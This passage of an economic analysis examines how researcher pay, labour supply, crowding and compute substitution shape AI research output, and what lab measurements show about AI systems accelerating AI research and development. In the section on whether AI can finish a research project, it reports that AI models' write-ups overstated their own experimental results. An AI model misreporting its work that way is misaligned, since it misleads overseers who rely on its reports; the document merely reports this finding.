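The $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers. Research and training accounted for about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, but that share may have fallen since, because sales have grown enormously. If it was still 60 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, research compute cost $5.9 billion, and staff made up 22 per cent of the combined cost of staff and research compute. If it had fallen to 30 per cent, staff made up 37 per cent. Most of those staff do not do research, so researchers' share of the research budget is probably well under a third.

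*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates that staff make up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. The estimate is based on an earlier generation of models and is a poor guide to budgets in 2026.

When staff are a small part of a lab's budget, even a large pay rise adds little to its costs. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year and, like MiniMax, spends 15 per cent of its budget on staff. If everyone's pay doubles, the lab's costs rise by $150 million, or 15 per cent. If compute takes 57 per cent of the budget, a 26 per cent rise in the price of compute would add about as much. A safety group that spends 80 per cent of its budget on staff would need 80 per cent more money to keep the same people if their pay doubled.

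Large compute budgets also make it worthwhile to pay more for skilled staff, including those who don't lead training runs. If Anthropic's staff grew at a steady rate during 2025, the company spent about $2.5 million on research compute per employee, and several times that per researcher.

### When too few researchers hold back research

A lab can replace some compute with people, because careful researchers design better experiments and avoid pointless ones. It can also replace some people with compute, by testing many ideas instead of choosing carefully among them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can substitute one for the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the cheapest mix will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

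Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

E = [a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

E is research effort, L is the number of researchers and C is compute, each measured relative to today's level. The weight a is researchers' share of today's research budget. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E = L^a × C^(1−a).

Suppose researchers account for a quarter of the research budget, and compute rises tenfold while their number stays the same.

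| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort with 10 times the compute | 3.1 times | 5.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Research effort with 100 times the compute | 3.9 times | 32 times | 60 times |
| Research added by one more researcher, with 10 times the compute | 9.5 times as much as today | 5.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Gain from doubling the researchers today | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Gain from doubling the researchers, with 10 times the compute | 63% | 19% | 8% |

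At a σ of 0.5, the shortage of researchers stalls progress. The first tenfold increase in compute roughly triples research effort, but the next adds only 26 per cent, and no amount of compute can raise effort above four times today's level. The lab now has too few people to use its chips well, so doubling the number of researchers is far more useful than it was before compute grew.

At a σ of 2, research effort keeps growing almost as fast as compute. An extra researcher is worth 2.6 times as much as before, because each one has more chips to work with, and the lab may have to pay accordingly. But the number of researchers barely limits the lab's progress, since doubling the entire research staff would add only 8 per cent to research effort.

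More compute raises a researcher's value at every σ in the table, so rising pay alone cannot show whether a shortage of researchers is slowing research.

A low σ also limits what researchers can do when chips are scarce. At a σ of 0.5, having ten times as many researchers while total compute stayed at today's level would raise research effort by only 29 per cent. A funder who pays researchers but gives them no access to chips could therefore get very little for the money, even if the recruits are excellent and no work is duplicated.

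### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the price of compute. If a lab doubles its compute per employee in response to a doubling of this ratio, σ is 1.

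Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs bought so much more of it that the estimated σ was 2.58. This suggests that compute is a good substitute for people.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a lab with bigger models may need bigger experiments. This version therefore uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a lab gains nothing from adding only researchers or only experiments.

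The same behaviour by a lab can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute relative to pay falls to a tenth of its old level, a lab buys 400 times as much compute per employee, and its largest model takes 1,000 times as much compute to train.

- Counted in raw compute, the price fell tenfold and the quantity per employee rose 400-fold. Since 10^2.6 is about 400, σ is 2.6.
- Counted in experiments the size of the largest model, the price rose 100-fold and the quantity per employee fell to 0.4 times its old level. Since 100^(−0.2) is about 0.4, σ is 0.2.

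The right measure, raw compute or the number of experiments, depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. If a lab can always learn what it needs from experiments of the same small size, it is raw compute. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model, even a thousandth, it is the number of experiments. In that case, ten times the compute gives researchers no more experiments if the models also become ten times as large. Much of the labs' spending on chips would then only keep their researchers as productive as before.

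The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Their headcounts include all staff, and much of their pay data came from job postings and salary websites. They had no series for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This holds constant the number of large experiments each lab could run, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio varied.

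The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. A σ below 1 means that a fixed number of researchers eventually limits research, whatever the lab spends on chips. But at 0.89, if researchers are a quarter of the budget, that limit is more than 50,000 times today's research effort, so it would hardly affect a lab's plans. The second estimate stays at or below 0.13 in every check, but all the checks rely on the same assumption about research compute.

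Whitfill and Wu see a case for each version. The first, which uses raw compute, has better data. The second adjusts for the size of the models, and this changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

### Judging a researcher's value from the budget

Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk take a much more favourable view of hiring in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They assume a σ of 1 and weights of 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for compute, so doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 per cent, while doubling compute raises it by 15 per cent.

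These weights come from American companies that sell research and development services, which spend about 80 per cent of their value added on staff. With these weights, compute that doubles every two years would by itself double output every ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents have grown at about that rate over five decades, but performance on machine learning tests has doubled every two and a half to three years. One possible reason is that AI has taken up a growing share of the world's computers, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that this share was constant. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had revenue equal to 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

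A research services company typically needs far less compute per person than an AI lab. If researchers are given a weight of 0.25, which is closer to the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 19 per cent instead of 74. The advice to hire more people therefore depends heavily on which company's accounts are used to set the weights.

Any estimate of this kind assumes that an input's share of spending reflects what a little more of it would add. That holds if a lab can buy as much as it wants at the going price, because it will keep buying until the last dollar spent on people yields as much as the last dollar spent on chips. But to hire more researchers, a lab has to offer higher pay, and its existing staff get raises too. If it faces a supply elasticity of 3.65, as in the earlier example of a lab with a tenth of the field's researchers, each additional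 recruit costs it 27 per cent more than the recruit's own pay. The lab therefore stops hiring while another researcher would still be worth 27 per cent more than their pay. If researchers account for 25 per cent of spending, their true weight is then about 30 per cent, or 40 per cent if the elasticity is only 1.

Jobs that a lab can't fill at the going rate have the same effect, because the lab would hire more people if it could. But if a lab pays researchers partly to keep them from rivals, its staff costs overstate how much research another person would add. Compute prices are a further complication, because the last chips a lab rents may cost much more than the average.

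These are good reasons to adjust spending shares, but probably not to discard them. If managers believed that another $1 million spent on researchers would produce ten times as much as the same sum on chips, they could make much higher offers and cancel some chip orders. Nvidia's dominance of the chip market does not undermine the method either, since a lab compares what chips add with the price it pays, even if that price is inflated. The shares are least reliable for the few people who can lead the largest training runs, because their share of the budget could greatly understate the value of hiring one more.

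### Whether people or chips run short first

Many researchers have said that they lack colleagues more than computers. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita describe a survey of AI researchers in the United States that they ran with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected more than 27,000 email addresses from people who had published in leading conferences and journals. Because academics dominated that list, they added technical staff at AI start-ups and other companies.

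Respondents named talent as the main reason their most important projects succeeded, and most would make it their first priority if they had more funding. They had to change their research plans more often for lack of talent or data than for lack of compute. Most also expected compute to matter no more to AI progress over the next decade than it had over the last.

However, respondents who used more compute worried more about getting it. Gelles and Kinoshita think that academics with few chips had already chosen topics that did not need many. They can correctly report that compute rarely disrupts their plans, even if they would do quite different research with a thousand times as much. The survey is therefore better evidence about universities than about frontier labs, and it predates the enormous compute budgets of 2026.

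Anthropic's accounts suggest that chips can be scarce even for a company with billions to spend. In a filing that Rijo quotes, the company attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to two items, one of which was the $5.0 billion it spent renting chips at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. According to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead but needed more than it had expected. A lab that suddenly has more money may therefore have to pay a premium for chips as well as for people.

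This does not establish that compute limits Anthropic's research more than people do. The company uses its chips for customers, research, model development and staff use of Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But customers and researchers compete for the same chips. If a customer would pay $2 million to use chips that cost $1 million to rent, and the lab cannot get any more, an experiment on those chips costs the lab $2 million in lost revenue. A boom in sales can therefore make experiments scarce even if the research budget has grown.

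The position may reverse once the chips arrive. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the twelve months after September 2026, about ten times its staff costs at the third-quarter rate. Some of its long-term contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use. If customer demand is lower than expected, the company could have idle chips that cost nothing extra to use, and a researcher who could make good use of them would be very valuable.

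Chips ordered today can be running in 12 to 18 months, while a new doctoral student takes about five years to train. A lab is therefore more likely to be limited by a shortage of compute in the first year after a surge in funding, and by a shortage of experienced researchers later. Organisations that need little compute can run short of people immediately, as METR did.

σ matters little to a lab that plans only to double one of its inputs. If researchers are a quarter of the research budget, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 60 per cent at a σ of 0.5 and by 72 per cent at a σ of 2. Doubling researchers alone raises it by 14 to 22 per cent over the same range. At unchanged pay, that would add 25 per cent to the research budget, so effort would grow somewhat less than spending, even if the new recruits were as good as the existing staff and no work was duplicated.

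## AI systems as a new supply of research labour

A lab that wants more research from people has to raise pay and often wait years for newcomers to train. If an AI system can already do the work, the lab only has to run more copies of it, and the number it can run depends on how many chips the lab has.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run about 20 million AI workers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could generate with the chips it uses to run finished models. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Chan and colleagues divide that total by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models generated on a test of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight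 hours, or one working day. But the estimate assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves no chips for OpenAI's customers.

This supply also grows quickly without any rise in pay. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the work a given chip can do on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year. A lab whose stock of chips grows as fast as the world's could therefore run about eight times as much AI labour each year as it did the year before. The 2.5-fold figure is uncertain, since the four estimates behind it range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold.

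Cheap AI labour also limits what a lab will pay a person for the same work. A researcher on $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day. If an AI system can do that day's work for $40, the lab has no reason to hire someone for it.

### If AI does four fifths of the tasks

A research project combines many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and judging the results. Flawless code does little to rescue a badly chosen question, so the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and the ones AI can't do may hold back the rest. Tadepalli models this as follows:

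R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort and L is the number of people. X is the amount of AI labour, measured by the number of people it could replace on the tasks AI can do. α is the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by the time people would spend on them. σ, the elasticity of substitution, here measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula applies once there is enough AI labour for people to stop working on the tasks AI can do. Until then, people and AI share those tasks, and R is L + X.

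Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, and σ is 0.5.

| AI labour, in researcher-equivalents | Research effort | Research added by one more person | Gain from 1% more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 400 | 5 times | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 12.5 times | 6 times | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 22 times | 19 times | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 25 times | 25 times | 1% |

Up to 400 units, each unit of AI labour has the same effect as hiring one more person, and the value of each researcher doesn't change. Beyond that point, all 100 people are working on the one-fifth of tasks that AI can't do, and each extra unit of AI labour adds less than the one before. Even if AI labour is free, research effort can't exceed 25 times its original level. Concentrating people on one-fifth of the tasks multiplies effort by five, and unlimited AI labour on the other tasks multiplies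 it by five again.

In general, the ceiling is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). With 80 per cent of tasks automated (α = 0.8), the ceiling is 5 times the original level if tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), and 62 times the original level if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

The effect on pay depends on how much AI labour there is. Near the ceiling, one more person adds 25 times as much research as before, so competing labs could bid pay up towards 25 times its old level. Pay would probably rise less than that, because each further discovery may be worth less when there are many more of them.

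Near the ceiling, the shortage of people again limits what money buys. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, doubling a field's payroll brings in 26 per cent more researchers and produces 26 per cent more research. That is the same percentage gain as with no AI, but from a starting level 25 times higher. A lab with 400 units of AI labour, by contrast, could double them and get 67 per cent more research without hiring anyone.

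The example also assumes that anyone can do the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that only 20 senior researchers can do them, and the other 80 people previously did everything else. Unlimited AI labour then raises research effort only fivefold. An extra senior researcher adds 25 times as much as before, and an extra junior researcher adds nothing. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, research effort would not rise, because the 20 seniors were already fully occupied.

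Tadepalli holds the number of people fixed, whereas the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a lab a fixed budget and lets it hire at the going wage. With σ at 0.5 and 80 per cent of tasks automatable, a lab in this model spends 20 per cent of its budget on people if AI labour costs the same as human labour, and 71 per cent if AI labour costs a hundredth as much. As the price of AI labour falls, the lab buys more of it but spends less on it in total, because extra AI work is of little use without human work to match it.

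Benjamin Jones also calculates how much automation a tenfold acceleration would require. In an example where machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending, AI must take over about half of the tasks people still do, however good it is at them. If it takes over 80 per cent of those tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they were.

### How long people could remain the bottleneck

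Benjamin Jones expects strong bottlenecks in most research. A study he co-wrote compared results across teams with different members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and it implies a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. Past experience is consistent with this. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not by itself made drug development much faster.

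The machines in these examples took over a narrow set of tasks. AI systems keep taking on new tasks, and Benjamin Jones agrees that this matters more than how well they do any particular one. The model allows much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research has much in common with these fields, but it also needs experiments, which use chips that could otherwise run AI workers.

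Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of tasks might shrink. Task length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled person, and the length that leading models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the 96 test tasks behind this trend, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. At that rate, a human share of 20 per cent would fall below 2 per cent within a year, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 25 times the original level to nearly 4,000 times. With the most pessimistic figure in Tadepalli's range, the human share would fall only to 7 per cent and the ceiling would rise to about 190 times.

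This extrapolation is fragile. If a lab's AI systems complete a task only half the time, somebody still has to check the results. The calculation also treats longer tasks as harder to automate, but deciding which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system. New tools can also create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments that Benjamin Jones cites, points out that computers transformed particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks in the field.

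Even so, the tasks that only people can do may not be the tightest limit. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips in 49 per cent of runs, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. In 80 per cent of runs, growth in the amount of AI labour each chip supplies was a tighter limit than the tasks that only people could do. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the results don't show whether that compute would run short first.

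### What the labs have measured

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far each was automated. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

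In the task model with a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 26 per cent of tasks would raise research effort by at most 83 per cent. Claude also helps people with the other 74 per cent, which this calculation leaves out.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

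METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

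If AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, and λ (the measure of crowding) is 0.75, research effort must have risen about 2.2-fold. When σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on 26 per cent of the tasks could not raise total research effort that much. Either AI's help with the remaining tasks matters a good deal, or tasks substitute for each other more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or METR's estimate is too high.

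In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company called a larger speed-up plausible in a confidential version of the report, and METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Researchers also disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fivefold gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain very likely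 an overestimate. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic report, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

If labour has a weight of a quarter in research effort and compute has the rest, with σ between them equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.75, then 40 times as much labour almost exactly doubles the speed of progress, which matches Anthropic's answer. Five times as much labour raises it by 35 per cent, so Redwood Research's guess can be right only if labour matters considerably more than its share of the budget suggests. If METR's later finding is right, the speed of progress has already doubled without anyone reporting a 40-fold gain, which favours Redwood Research's guess.

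In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could have ended at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any lab spends on AI labour. In Benjamin Jones's model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, cheaper AI labour alone would reduce the share of spending that goes to AI labour. Such a large rise therefore suggests that AI systems took on new tasks, though OpenAI may also have been adopting tools it could have used earlier.

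Google DeepMind has found a smaller effect. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International reported that in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, but some of the gains may have come after those measurements.

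Much more code doesn't necessarily mean much faster research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But if coding used to take half of researchers' time and the other tasks became no faster, a lab whose tasks can't substitute for each other would at most double its output, even if coding now took no time. Some of the extra work is also less valuable. In an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* summarises, 27 per cent of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building convenient dashboards.

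### Whether AI can finish a research project

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the systems had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

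*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they show that doing all the engineering is not enough to produce research that experts accept.

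The problem remains with newer models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

AI systems do better at individual decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025, about as well as the researchers, and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research taste may therefore not remain a human task. But a project requires a long series of such choices, and the difficult points may be ones where the researcher was already struggling.

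### Demand for junior and senior researchers

Anthropic reports some of the largest gains from AI labour, yet its staff has kept growing 2.7-fold a year. This suggests that AI systems cannot yet replace researchers in general, since labs would have less reason to hire people if they could. It is only limited evidence, because fast-growing sales explain much of the hiring and most of the new staff are not researchers.

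Anthropic may be hiring as many juniors as before, even though their share of its technical hiring has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025. This would be true if technical hiring tripled over that period, which would be roughly in line with the company's growth. All the additional posts would then have gone to more experienced people, and AI would have stopped junior hiring from growing with the company without reducing it.

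Experienced people may also get more out of AI systems. In a typical session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Claude does more work per instruction for users who know the subject better. However, experts complete their tasks only modestly more often than intermediate users, and people in other major occupations succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. This suggests that the ability to write code is becoming less valuable, and that knowing what the code should do will stay valuable for longer. The study covers Claude Code users in general, though, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier researchers.

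The effect should therefore differ by role as well as by seniority. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. A junior research engineer who mainly implements other people's ideas competes most directly with AI systems, while a senior engineer who can tell why a large training run failed is harder to replace. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

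AI and star pay both widen the pay gap between junior and senior researchers, but salary data could help to separate their effects. The pay of the best-paid American researchers was already rising faster than the average before 2021, years before labs had capable coding agents. If AI is replacing juniors, their pay should have weakened since 2025, most of all in jobs that consist mainly of coding. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers. Pay data broken down the same way would make it possible to test this.

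## What a doubled budget buys when the effects are combined

A single calculation can combine the effects of rising pay, weaker recruits, crowding and the cost of compute. The figures show how much faster a whole field, such as all AI labs together, might progress soon after its budget doubles. They are only illustrations, because most of the inputs are assumptions.

### Doubling the payroll

The simplest case is a field that needs only people and pays them all the same. Suppose that:

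- the supply elasticity η is 1, so the number of researchers grows with the payroll raised to the power η/(1+η), which is 1/2
- ability follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent a of 3 and employers hire the best people first, so ability-adjusted labour grows with the number of researchers raised to the power 1 − 1/a, which is 2/3
- λ, the measure of crowding, is 0.75, so the rate of discovery grows with ability-adjusted labour raised to the power 3/4.

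Multiplying the exponents gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A doubled payroll brings in 41 per cent more researchers, who supply 26 per cent more ability-adjusted labour and make discoveries 19 per cent faster. To double the rate of discovery, the field would need sixteen times its original payroll.

The exponents multiply because each one converts a percentage change in one quantity into a percentage change in the next. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule for chains of effects in AI research. In the 2026 version of their model, Ekerdt and Wu also adjust labour for ability before raising it to the power λ. Crowding then applies only to the labour the money buys, so a pessimistic figure for pay doesn't exaggerate the crowding.

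Assuming equal pay makes the result a little too low if weaker recruits would accept lower pay. If pay is proportional to ability, the field can afford more recruits, and the gain is 23 per cent.

### Doubling the whole budget

Now suppose the field also needs compute. It spends $1 billion a year on research, of which $300 million pays 600 researchers $500,000 each and $700 million buys compute. The price of compute stays the same however much the field buys. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is 1, so labs keep spending 30 per cent of their budgets on people.

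When the budget doubles, the field has $600 million for people and $1.4 billion for compute. It employs about 849 researchers at $707,000 each. The 249 newcomers do as much work as 156 of the original staff. Ability-adjusted labour rises by 26 per cent and compute doubles, so research effort is multiplied by 1.26^0.3 × 2^0.7, an increase of 74 per cent. After allowing for crowding, discoveries come 52 per cent faster.

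If equally able researchers were available in unlimited numbers at $500,000, the field would hire 600 more, and discoveries would come 68 per cent faster. Scarcity reduces that gain to 52 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, crowding accounts for half the gap between the doubled budget and the actual gain, higher pay for three eighths, and weaker recruits for one eighth.

In general, if people take a share p of research spending and σ is 1, the rate of discovery grows with the budget raised to this power:

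λ × [p × η/(1+η) × (1 − 1/a) + (1 − p)]

With the assumptions above, that is 0.6, so an organisation's mix of spending matters a great deal. For a field of safety groups that spend 80 per cent of their money on people, the power is 0.35 and a doubled budget speeds up discovery by 27 per cent.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest. In the rows for AI labour, labs can buy as much AI labour as they want at a constant price, and "payroll" includes that spending.

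| Change from the main case | Faster discovery if the whole budget doubles | Faster discovery if the payroll doubles in a field that needs only people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 19% |
| Supply after one year (η = 0.5) | 49% | 12% |
| Supply after ten years (η = 3) | 56% | 30% |
| Ability more unequal (a = 2) | 50% | 14% |
| More crowding (λ = 0.4) | 25% | 10% |
| Much more crowding (λ = 0.2) | 12% | 5% |
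| People and compute are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 45% | – |
| People and compute cannot substitute at all (σ = 0) | 34% | – |
| Compute becomes 20 per cent dearer | 38% | – |
| AI labour takes half of spending on labour | 60% | 41% |
| AI labour can replace any researcher | 68% | 68% |

Crowding changes the result most when the whole budget doubles. Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.4, the value measured for tests of a chess program, halves the gain. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates from research on economic growth and found an average λ of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research resources by labour, so 0.2 may be too low for AI labs, but it is still a reason not to treat 0.75 as a cautious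 value.

The supply elasticity matters much less to a lab that spends most of its money on compute. Even if no new researchers were available at any price, doubling the lab's budget would speed up discovery by 44 per cent. A 20 per cent rise in the price of compute would reduce the speed-up more than the lack of new researchers would. In a field that needs only people, though, the supply elasticity matters about as much as crowding does, and at an elasticity of zero the extra money does not speed up discovery at all.

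When σ is below 1, labs respond to higher pay by spending a larger share of their budgets on people, because compute is a poor replacement for them. At a σ of 0.5, the payroll grows 2.4-fold and compute only 1.8-fold. Much of the extra payroll goes into raising pay, so the labs as a group would do better to restrain their hiring. Even in the main case, spending all the extra money on compute would speed up discovery by 59 per cent instead of 52. But a single lab has little reason to hold back, since its rivals bear most of the cost of the higher pay its hiring causes.

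AI labour helps most when labs can keep adding it in place of people. Once the tasks still done by people limit overall progress, the gain from a doubled budget returns to about 52 per cent. The rows for AI labour also treat the chips that run AI workers as separate from those used for experiments.

Several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction. If η is 0.5, a is 2 and λ is 0.4, doubling the budget speeds up discovery by 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for doubling the payroll in a field that needs only people.

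### Which inputs anyone has measured

The share of spending that goes to people is the only input to the main case that comes from AI companies' accounts. Those accounts rarely show how much compute goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Whitfill and Wu used a press report in which spending on training was three times spending on research compute. The two sources may define training differently.

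The difference matters if only experiments count as research. Removing a tenth of the compute from the example raises people's share of the research budget from 30 to 32 per cent, and doubling the budget then speeds up discovery by 50 per cent. Removing three quarters of the compute raises their share to 63 per cent and lowers the gain to 35 per cent.

The supply elasticity of 1 is a guess for the first year or two, informed by studies of research workers outside AI. Setting the Pareto exponent to 3 assumes that ability is less unequal than inventors' incomes. The σ of 1 is a compromise between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and roughly zero. The λ of 0.75 doesn't come from a measurement in AI. Anthropic's payments for chips at short notice suggest that the price of compute would probably rise after a sudden doubling of the budget.

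### Counting lower ability twice

A study that compares progress with the number of researchers but ignores their ability attributes the effect of weaker recruits to crowding. If a is 3 and the true λ is 0.75, such a study would find a λ of 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5. Anyone who then adjusted separately for ability would conclude that a doubled payroll speeds up discovery by 12 per cent, rather than the correct 19 per cent.

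Ekerdt and Wu show how much this kind of error can change estimates of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. If the newcomers were as able as their predecessors, β would be 1.8. Allowing for their lower ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which in Ekerdt and Wu's model means β is a little over half as large.

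Two kinds of evidence can separate the fall in average ability from crowding. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, average ability falls when researchers become a larger share of the workforce, while crowding depends on their total number. If the population and the number of researchers both doubled, crowding would increase but average ability would not fall. Hiring from further down the pool also changes the spread of researchers' earnings, which crowding does not.

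The main case may contain this error. If λ is about 0.87, as Ekerdt and Wu's argument suggests, a doubled budget speeds up discovery by 62 per cent instead of 52.

### Using one firm's elasticity for the whole field

*Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2025) estimates how much American firms have to raise inventors' pay to employ more of them, using data on about 900 listed firms between 1975 and 2014. Lehr examined what happened after a firm's share price rose, since good news about a business usually makes it want to expand.

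On average, firms had to raise pay by about 4.4 per cent to employ 10 per cent more inventors, which implies a supply elasticity of 2.3. Firms with above-median numbers of inventors had to raise pay by about 7.5 per cent, while smaller firms hardly had to raise it. At these elasticities, doubling the payroll would increase the number of inventors by 62 per cent at the average firm, 49 per cent at a large firm and 100 per cent at a small firm.

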